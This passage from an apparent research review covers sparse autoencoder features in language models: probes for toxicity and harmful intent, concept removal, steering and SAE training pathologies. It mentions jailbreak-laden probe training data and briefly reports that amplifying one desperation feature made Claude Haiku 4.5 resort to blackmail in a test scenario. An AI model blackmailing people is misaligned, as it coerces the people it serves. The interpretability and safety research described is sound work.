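The same thing happened across 60 of the tasks. Sparse probes won 2.2 percent of comparisons on the last token, 19.6 percent when only they could use the whole text, and 8.7 percent when both kinds of probe could. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that weak baselines explain some earlier reports in favour of SAE probes. One of these, by Gallifant and co-workers, found that SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets, but compared them only with dense probes on a single token. It also let the SAE probes use every SAE feature, so its results don't show that a few features are enough.

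A single feature can be enough for a task without capturing the concept. In a test for the phrase "living room", one feature reached an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature is not active on the French phrase. A feature that recognises English insults might be just as narrow, and testing it only in English wouldn't reveal this.

Sparse features did help on one dataset, of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. About a quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three large language models. On the mislabelled sentences, one SAE feature gave the right answer more often than a dense probe, even though both had learned from the faulty labels. A classifier that uses a single feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels. This could be useful for toxicity, where labels are also unreliable, but across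 all the sentences the feature and the probe were about equally accurate.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about harmful intent, a concept close to toxicity. A request has harmful intent if the user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. The team trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless requests.

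Many requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as those that only asked how many words a harmful sentence contained. A separate test set had requests from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new disguises, to check whether the probes had learned the concept or just the peculiarities of the training set.

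A linear probe on all dense dimensions had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Using five or more features closed most of the gap with the dense probe on familiar requests, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. But the sparse probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe on new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the sparse and dense probes.

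Some of the loss comes from the SAE itself. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. Because this probe could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of features, the missing information must have been in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

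The team offers several other explanations and suspects that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, even for a perfect SAE. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely. It may also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as the real ones, in which case restricting a probe to a few features would not particularly favour the real ones.

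SAE features did help the team find such patterns in its own data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless requests included questions. The team corrected the dataset, which presumably helped the dense probe too. SAE features may not be necessary for finding such flaws, since Kantamneni and colleagues had already traced a similar one with a dense probe by checking which tokens in ordinary text activated it most.

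After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cite a growing number of negative results as their reason for testing SAEs against random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Whether a perfect SAE would do better

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who worked on an earlier method for editing classifiers with SAE features, disputed what the probing experiments show about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations completely into human-understandable features, sparse probes on those features might not generalise much better than dense probes. On this view, the experiments tested the claim that classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that claim could be false however good the SAE is.

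A forum commenter, demian till, gave a reason to expect this. A concept may consist of more basic features than a sparse probe is allowed to use. If there were 40 equally common kinds of toxic text and a perfect SAE had one feature for each, a probe limited to 20 features would detect only half of the toxic texts. A dense probe could use the sum of all 40 feature directions as its single direction. The sparse probe would do worse even though the SAE was perfect, and a researcher would be right to conclude that toxicity takes 40 features.

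Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly conceded that even a model's "true" features might help probes only slightly. But Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, replied to Marks that the size of the gap still mattered. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to dense ones. He thought a large gap on a task as important as detecting harmful intent suggested that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or harmful intent was not a real concept for the model.

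The argument about perfect SAEs makes one feature's poor performance weaker evidence that an SAE is bad. But the real SAEs did lose relevant information, as the reconstruction test showed.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people read the descriptions of the features and decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a similar test with a language model instead of people. On three tasks where sparse probes performed poorly when the data changed, the model ranked eight features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in the data.

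## Does removing a few sparse features remove a concept more cleanly than removing neurons?

For topics, emotions and grammar, weakening sparse features usually removes a concept with less damage to related concepts than weakening residual dimensions does. But the best results come from weakening many features by different amounts rather than deleting a few. Switching off a few toxicity features made models moderately less toxic, and stronger effects required a different kind of intervention.

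### Overlap and separability

Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAE features with residual dimensions, which they call neurons, in Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their five datasets, none of which covers toxicity, have labels for news topics (AG News), types of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia), emotions, parts of speech, and named entities such as people and places.

They first measured how much the concepts in each dataset overlapped in the units they activated. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent for Gemma's residual dimensions and 18 percent for an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had less overlap than the smaller SAE on every dataset.

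However, a unit can have a high average activation without responding to the concept. A residual dimension with large values on all text would appear on every list, and transformers often have a few dimensions like that. The 38 percent figure may therefore overstate how many concepts a typical dimension is involved in.

Their other measure, the separability score, uses the full range of a unit's activations. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of all $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

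$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

A unit's score is 0 if its activations look the same for every concept and 1 if no two concepts' activations overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units. Gemma's residual dimensions scored between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the dataset, and four SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.71. Every SAE scored higher than the residual dimensions on every dataset.

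A layer's score describes how well a typical unit separates concepts, so a high score doesn't mean that a concept is concentrated in a few units. In the example of toxicity spread evenly over 100 neurons, each neuron has a separability of about 0.17, so the layer also scores 0.17. Rotating the axes to put the whole concept on one axis gives that axis a score of 0.96, but the other 99 axes score 0, so the layer's average drops to 0.01.

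Fereidouni and colleagues also give a unit the full score of 1 if it is active for only one concept. This rule probably favours SAEs, because a rarely active feature can meet the condition by chance, whereas residual dimensions are active on every input.

### Full masking and partial suppression

To test removal, Fereidouni and colleagues changed the output of the last transformer block and measured how often the model still gave the right label, such as "sports" for a news story. They defined selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts.

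Full masking, which sets the units most active for a concept to zero, was usually the least selective method on SAEs. With one 65,000-feature SAE, masking the features for one part of speech lowered accuracy by 67.6 points both on that part of speech and on the other three. The most active features were evidently necessary for the whole task.

Partial suppression takes account of how strongly each activation points to the target concept. The team's own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), starts from the probability that an activation $x$ came from the target concept $c$, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

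$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} f_m(x)}$$

It then replaces $x$ with

$$x' = \big(1 - \pi_c(x)\big)\,x$$

if $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's average for the target concept, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The 100-neuron example shows why APP works better on separable units. On a single neuron, an activation of 0.4, the toxic average, has only a 52 percent probability of coming from toxic text, so APP roughly halves it and does much the same to activations on harmless text. On the rotated axis, the toxic average is 4 and the probability is 99.97 percent, so APP removes almost the whole activation but leaves activations near the harmless average of 0 as they were.

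The table gives APP's selectivity in Gemma, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Residual dimensions | SAE 16k, L0 116 | SAE 16k, L0 285 | SAE 65k, L0 93 | SAE 65k, L0 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 21.6 | 38.2 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| DBpedia | 11.3 | 31.2 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 |

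With a similar measure based on the model's confidence included, APP was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Both exceptions involved parts of speech and the sparser 16,000-feature SAE. AURA, which weakens units according to their AUROC, was more selective on SAE features in all 40 comparisons, but full masking was more selective on them in only 19. The advantage of SAEs therefore depends on treating features differently, and simply deleting the top features may give no advantage.

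Wider SAEs were usually better. But the 65,000-feature SAE did worse than the 16,000-feature one on emotions in the sparser pair, and on parts of speech and news topics in the less sparse pair.

Between SAEs of the same width, the sparser one (with the lower L0) had the higher separability score on every dataset but was less selective under APP in 7 of 10 comparisons. For parts of speech, selectivity was 21.6 points for the 16,000-feature SAE with an L0 of 116 and 38.2 for the one with an L0 of 285. Fereidouni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between separability and the average selectivity of the partial methods, across both models. Much of that correlation probably comes from the large gap between residual dimensions and SAEs, because separability predicted poorly which SAE would be more selective under APP.

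The comparison with residual dimensions also doesn't match the strength of the interventions. On news topics, applying APP to residual dimensions lowered accuracy by 35.6 points on the target topic and 0.8 points on the others. Applying it to the sparser 65,000-feature SAE lowered accuracy by 62.4 and 2.2 points. Because APP has no strength setting, these figures don't show whether a stronger intervention on residual dimensions could have removed as much with the same damage to the other topics. Fereidouni and colleagues also didn't test projecting out a single direction, which would be a stronger baseline than weakening dimensions one by one.

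In Gemma, APP did little damage to general text prediction, raising perplexity by less than 0.9 in every test. In the DeepSeek model, APP raised perplexity by 0.03 to 0.27 on residual dimensions but by 1.3 to 7.1 on SAE features, and the SAE was no more selective on emotions. The SAE came from a collection built for Llama 3.1 8B, from which the DeepSeek model was derived, and this mismatch may explain some of the increase. Still, these results show that a method can spare the other labels in a dataset and damage the model in ways that tests on those labels don't detect.

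### Switching off toxicity features

Making a model's writing less toxic is a different task from removing a label from its answer. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features on toxic text generation, using two layers each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

To find toxicity features, they fed the SAEs a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They picked either the five features with the strongest activations or the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer. Choosing the features active on the most tokens worked better. This procedure tends to select features for offensive vocabulary, so it could easily miss features for politely worded hostility.

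Goyal and colleagues compared two interventions. Feature ablation sets a toxicity feature's activation to zero. Feature steering subtracts a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - s\,a_f^{\max}\,d_f$$

Here $a_f^{\max}$ is the highest activation the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and the strength $s$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. They applied this in three ways:

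| Type of steering | Where it acts | Features used |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Every token | The single most effective feature |
| Per input | Every token, if any token activates a toxicity feature | The most strongly activated feature |
| Per token | Only tokens that activate a toxicity feature | All activated features |

They scored the results with Detoxify on the same 1,199 difficult prompts that Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used. Ablation lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO outperformed ablation in both models, and LM-Steer, which alters word embeddings, outperformed it in Gemma.

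Constant steering reduced toxicity much more. Subtracting a single feature direction at a strength of 2.5 brought Gemma's toxicity down to 0.11, compared with 0.245 for Yang and colleagues' DPO-trained Gemma on these prompts. Goyal and colleagues report that their stronger settings beat competing methods by up to 20 percent. They tried the features one at a time and reported the most effective, so their scores for constant steering are somewhat optimistic.

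One likely reason for the gap between ablation and steering is that the features are rarely active. For two of the best features, fewer than 0.5 percent of activations were above zero, and zeroing a feature that is already off changes nothing. Constant steering acts on every token, even when the feature is off. At a strength of 2.5, it subtracts two and a half times the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, which pushes the residual stream far beyond the point where the feature is absent. It is therefore less like removing a feature than like subtracting a probe direction, which also greatly reduced toxicity in the earlier DPO studies.

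Steering reduced GPT-2's fluency more than Gemma's. Steering with one feature in layer 5 cut GPT-2's toxicity almost to zero, but at strengths of 1.5 and above, GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent. Toxicity classifiers score nonsense as non-toxic, so the near-zero figure means little. Per-input and per-token steering preserved GPT-2's fluency much better but reduced toxicity less. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in most settings. Scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and language barely changed in either model, even at the highest strength. The largest drop, about 6 percent, was in GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

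The chat version of Gemma could also still discuss toxic language after steering. When Goyal and colleagues asked it about the history of a swearword or why slurs are harmful, it answered much as before, although per-token steering censored or garbled some of the offensive words. They judged this by reading the answers and did not measure it.

Constant steering worked less well with wider SAEs. Gemma's toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the wider SAE had split toxicity into narrower features and steering used only one of them. When Goyal and colleagues steered with the sum of all the toxicity features in a layer, the gap shrank to 0.01. This helps explain why wider SAEs usually did better in Fereidouni and colleagues' tests. APP weakens every relevant feature together, so splitting a concept among several features barely reduces its effect.

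*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour wasn't the best way to steer it. Other features whose directions lay close to a probe's direction steered about as well as the chosen ones, so adding them to the selection can help.

Goyal and colleagues did not compare their approach with any method that weakens individual neurons. Their results therefore show that a few sparse features are enough to reduce toxicity, but not that sparse features do this more cleanly than neurons.

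### Gating individual residual dimensions

Interventions on dense dimensions can also be selective. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, started from a standard steering vector $v$, the average activation on non-toxic text minus the average on toxic text. Two existing methods, CAST and DSAS, already decide at each token whether to add this vector or how much of it to add. GAPS also decides which residual dimensions to change:

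$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The number $g(h)$, between 0 and 1, is the decision from CAST or DSAS, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Each of the two masks contains a 0 or a 1 for every dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry.

The separability mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed in advance and keeps a dimension only if its AUROC for toxic text is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. With the toxicity experiment's 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples, the AUROC must be below 0.46 or above 0.54. Unlike AURA, the mask also keeps dimensions with lower activations on toxic text than on non-toxic text.

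The posterior mask $m^{\text{post}}$ changes from token to token. It selects a dimension only if its current activation is more likely under the distribution for toxic text than under the one for non-toxic text. In the 100-neuron example, it selects any neuron with an activation above 0.2. That would be about 58 of the 100 neurons on toxic text but still about 42 on harmless text, so the method also needs $g(h)$ to identify harmless tokens.

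Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods by the lowest toxicity each could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3 percent. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
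| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with separability mask | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS with posterior mask | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both masks (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.32 |

In Gemma, toxic continuations fell from 326 of 5,000 to 176 with DSAS and 24 with GAPS. The team chose the threshold of seven standard errors using this experiment, but the result doesn't depend on it much, since thresholds from five to nine gave toxicity rates between 0.40 and 0.70 percent. In Qwen, adding the separability mask to the posterior mask made the result slightly worse.

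The posterior mask alone beat the separability mask alone in seven of eight settings, which covered both models, both token-level methods and two tasks (removing toxicity and removing everyday concepts such as football). It was more useful to know which dimensions currently looked toxic than which ones could distinguish toxic text.

The masks also change the steering direction, because setting some entries of $v$ to zero produces a new vector. The posterior mask depends on the current activations, so this vector can differ at every token. GAPS shows that suppressing toxicity selectively doesn't require an SAE, but like the earlier experiments that subtracted a direction, it doesn't reveal where toxicity is stored. It is still unclear which approach is cleaner, because the GAPS experiments didn't test an SAE method and used different models, prompts and scoring from those of Goyal and colleagues.

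### Removing single units from a chemistry model

Work on a chemistry model contrasts single dimensions with single features more directly. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) studied SMI-TED, which compresses a molecule, written as a string of characters, into 768 numbers and then reconstructs the string. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on those numbers.

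They changed each of the 768 dimensions in turn, setting it to its average on the 100 molecules where its value was highest and the 100 where it was lowest. Only 14 dimensions caused the model to write an invalid string, and none produced a different valid molecule. They then zeroed each of 2,501 active SAE features on up to 100 molecules that activated it. For 749 of these (30 percent), the model wrote a valid but different molecule at least once. In one example, zeroing a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl group with a chain of carbon atoms and kept the rest of the molecule.

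The result fits the idea that a feature collects information that the model spreads over many dimensions, but it is weak evidence about neurons in the strict sense. Like residual dimensions, the 768 numbers have no nonlinearity acting on each one, so even a single direction for carbonyl groups would probably be spread thinly over many of them. Resetting one number would then barely affect the carbonyl group.

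The two interventions also differ in size. The SAE represents each molecule with only 80 active features, so zeroing one may remove much more of the vector than resetting one of the 768 dimensions to its average. The SAE's reconstruction also misses about 3 percent of the variance in the vectors, which may account for some of the altered molecules. A fairer test would change a random direction by the same amount as each feature and count how often the molecule changed.

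Cohen and colleagues also predicted whether molecules are toxic to mitochondria, which is unrelated to toxic language. Models trained on the dimensions and on the features did this equally well. Of the 768 dimensions, 213 were statistically significant predictors, compared with only 19 of the 6,144 features. This difference is not strong evidence that the SAE made the concept compact, because the dataset has only 3,742 molecules, fewer than the number of features. Even if every feature were irrelevant, about 300 should have passed the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Finding only 19 suggests that the test was poor at detecting relevant features, so the true number could be much higher.

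### Do interpretable features steer well?

To remove a concept with an SAE, researchers usually look for a feature whose description matches the concept. This works only if the features that are easy to describe also control what the model writes.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested the idea on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE features and tried to make the model work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The test is therefore about adding concepts rather than removing them. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

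$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and any answer with a zero gets 0. This penalises steering that is strong enough to insert the concept but ruins the text.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did much worse at both steering and detecting the concepts. They also did worse than the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept, a direction that takes only 144 labelled examples to calculate. The concepts came from the SAEs' own feature descriptions, which should have given SAEs an advantage.

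Part of the problem was the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, closed most of the gap by choosing features for their effect on the model's output. The inputs that activate a feature were a poor predictor of how well it steers.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, but less well than prompting. They filtered out features with little effect on the output and kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result applies to carefully chosen features rather than typical ones.

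Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, examined the link between interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. They scored steering with the AxBench procedure.

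The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs (L0 of about 50) and had disappeared by an L0 of about 520.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on the two-point scale, and their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability doesn't predict utility among the features that steer best. The evidence is indirect, because they compared each SAE's overall interpretability with the steering scores of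 its selected features. Within one SAE, the more interpretable of the selected features may still steer better.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that they could partly predict how much steering a feature needs without first experimenting on the model. They based the prediction on the number and closeness of similar decoder directions, and it became weaker in later layers.

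One reason descriptions can mislead is that features with similar descriptions can affect the model's output differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a note from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both were active on the word "green" and made green-related words more probable. When the team asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

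The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer when the team asked for the code for green. In a similar comparison, several features related to desperation looked alike, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the team amplified it. That feature was connected to others for acting on desperation, while the rest were connected to features for discussing it.

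Goel and colleagues tested this more systematically on ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group could change the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of that one feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Opus averaged 0.446 when given the texts that activated each feature and the words the feature made more probable. Adding the list of downstream features improved the average to 0.355, which is still much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

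## Why does one concept still take several sparse features?

A concept can take several sparse features because the model represents it in several parts, or because the SAE splits something the model represents as a whole. Most of the causes researchers have found lie in the SAE. Its width, sparsity and random starting weights can all change the number of features while the language model stays the same.

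### One label for several things

Jigsaw groups insults, threats, obscenity and identity attacks under toxicity, but they affect the next word differently, so representing them separately should help a model predict text. If a model does this, even a perfect SAE will need several features for toxicity. The separate directions for swearwords, milder insults and sexual terms in GPT-2 Medium are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

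Spelling is easier than toxicity for testing whether features follow human labels, because nobody disputes which words begin with B. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with that letter. This feature matched the letter closely in only 5 percent of cases. The feature for B, for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Many of these features seemed to track something like "this letter near the start", which is a sensible concept but differs from the label. A toxicity feature could likewise track a concept that is close to toxicity but not the same, and a probe would then need other features to correct for the difference.

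### Feature splitting

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE, including one for letters and another for digits.

Training an SAE for sparsity encourages it to split one concept across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it needs three features to cover "blue". Similarly, if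 an SAE learned separate features for insults about intelligence, appearance and nationality, it would need all three to cover "insult".

Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations like these by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of the first. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE described each of them with about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions.

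### Is there a right size for an SAE?

Leask and colleagues found that narrow SAEs miss some concepts altogether, so they aren't clearly a better choice than wide SAEs, which combine concepts. The researchers added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Some features increased the error because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Others reduced it, so they must have carried new information. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar.

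Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their small SAEs were incomplete and their large ones contained features that combined simpler ones, so they doubt that any single width gives canonical units. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task. The number of features for toxicity would then always depend on the SAE.

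Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse "atomic" features, then, given a suitable level of sparsity, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. A broad feature lost through splitting should also return once the SAE is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrow ones.

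Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a counterpart in every larger SAE, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). The best feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew and then improved again, as the theory predicts. But when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features, rather than from the size of the SAE.

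These results make features look more stable than Leask and colleagues suggest, although nearly a third of the directions did not persist. The results also come from embeddings of whole texts, and a language model's activations on single tokens may behave differently.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting, which produces narrow features with recognisable meanings. In absorption, a general feature appears to work, but it fails to activate in certain cases because a more specific feature activates instead.

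Suppose a model represents insults along a direction $a$ and slurs along a perpendicular direction $b$, both of length 1, and that every slur is also an insult. An ordinary insult produces the activation vector $a$, and a slur produces $a + b$. Out of 1,000 tokens, 30 are ordinary insults and 10 are slurs.

The obvious SAE has an insult feature that is active on all 40 and a slur feature that is active on 10. In a sparser solution, the insult feature responds to $a - b$. This gives $(a-b)\cdot a = 1$ on an ordinary insult, as before, but $(a-b)\cdot(a+b) = 0$ on a slur. The slur feature then uses $a + b$ as its decoder direction, so it rebuilds the whole vector by itself.

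| | Insult and slur features, no absorption | Insult and slur features, full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on an ordinary insult | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on a slur | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation over 1,000 tokens | 50 | 40 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them, and it favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues proved this for every degree of absorption $\delta$ from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an ordinary insult and $p_{11}$ the probability of a slur, the average penalty is

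$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Their proof leaves out the lengths of the decoder directions, which Templeton and colleagues include in their penalty. The absorbing direction $a + b$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so with that penalty the total falls from 50 to about 44 instead of 40. Absorption still pays, but less.

The insult feature activates only on insults, but it misses a quarter of them. To detect those, a probe also needs the slur feature. If the SAE had a separate feature for each common slur, the probe would need all of those features too.

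People sometimes quote a slur without insulting anyone. Chanin and colleagues tested a similar case in an artificial dataset, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The SAE then learned partial absorption, meaning that when both were present, its general feature was still active, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues found full absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a feature for that word instead. The "short" feature's direction had only a small component along a probe for the letter S, but the feature was so strongly active that it contributed about as much along the probe as the general feature normally did. Zeroing the "short" feature badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter, but it had no effect once they had removed the component along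 the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

Zhang and colleagues studied the same spelling task and doubt that absorption requires a strict hierarchy. In one SAE with about 4,000 features, the feature for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding", a token that doesn't begin with S. Nearly all the absorbing features similarly overlapped with the letter's feature instead of being special cases of it. This was a Top-K SAE, and the general feature had usually passed its own threshold but was dropped because other features were stronger. So a feature for violent language could displace a toxicity feature on some threats, even though it is also active on film reviews.

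### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low mixes concepts together. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice that trades sparsity against accurate reconstruction.

They built artificial activations from known features, so they could check what an SAE had learned. The simplest test had five features, with two active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it mixed some of the common feature's direction into the other four. The SAE had too few active features to represent everything present, so it reconstructed the activations better on average when each feature included part of the features that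 usually occur with it. When the common feature tended to be absent if the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of its direction instead.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem and can favor an incorrect SAE over the correct one. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had an error of 2.73, while an SAE made from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit.

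If insults are common in arguments about politics, an SAE with too low an L0 may put part of the insult direction into its politics feature and part of the politics direction into its insult feature. A probe for insults would then need both features, the insult feature to find insults and the politics feature to subtract politics.

For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probes worked best at an L0 (the number of active features per token) of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs of mixing in Gemma at an L0 of 2,000. The ordinary SAE that Härle and colleagues trained on toxicity data had a similar L0 of about 2,000, so mixing may be one reason why its best toxicity feature was so weak. Härle and colleagues used a different model, though, and the correct L0 probably varies between models.

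### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed of an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and just 30 percent of the features stayed the same. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did.

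Features that don't reappear when an SAE is retrained aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature had a counterpart in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The unstable features mattered less for predicting the next token and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Although these features changed individually from run to run, together they spanned much the same subspace.

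The random seed used to train an SAE can change how many features a probe needs for a concept, even when the features cover the same plane. For example, threats might have a direction within a plane that every SAE covers with two features. A probe needs only one feature if the seed places it along the threat direction, but needs two if another seed turns both features by 45 degrees.

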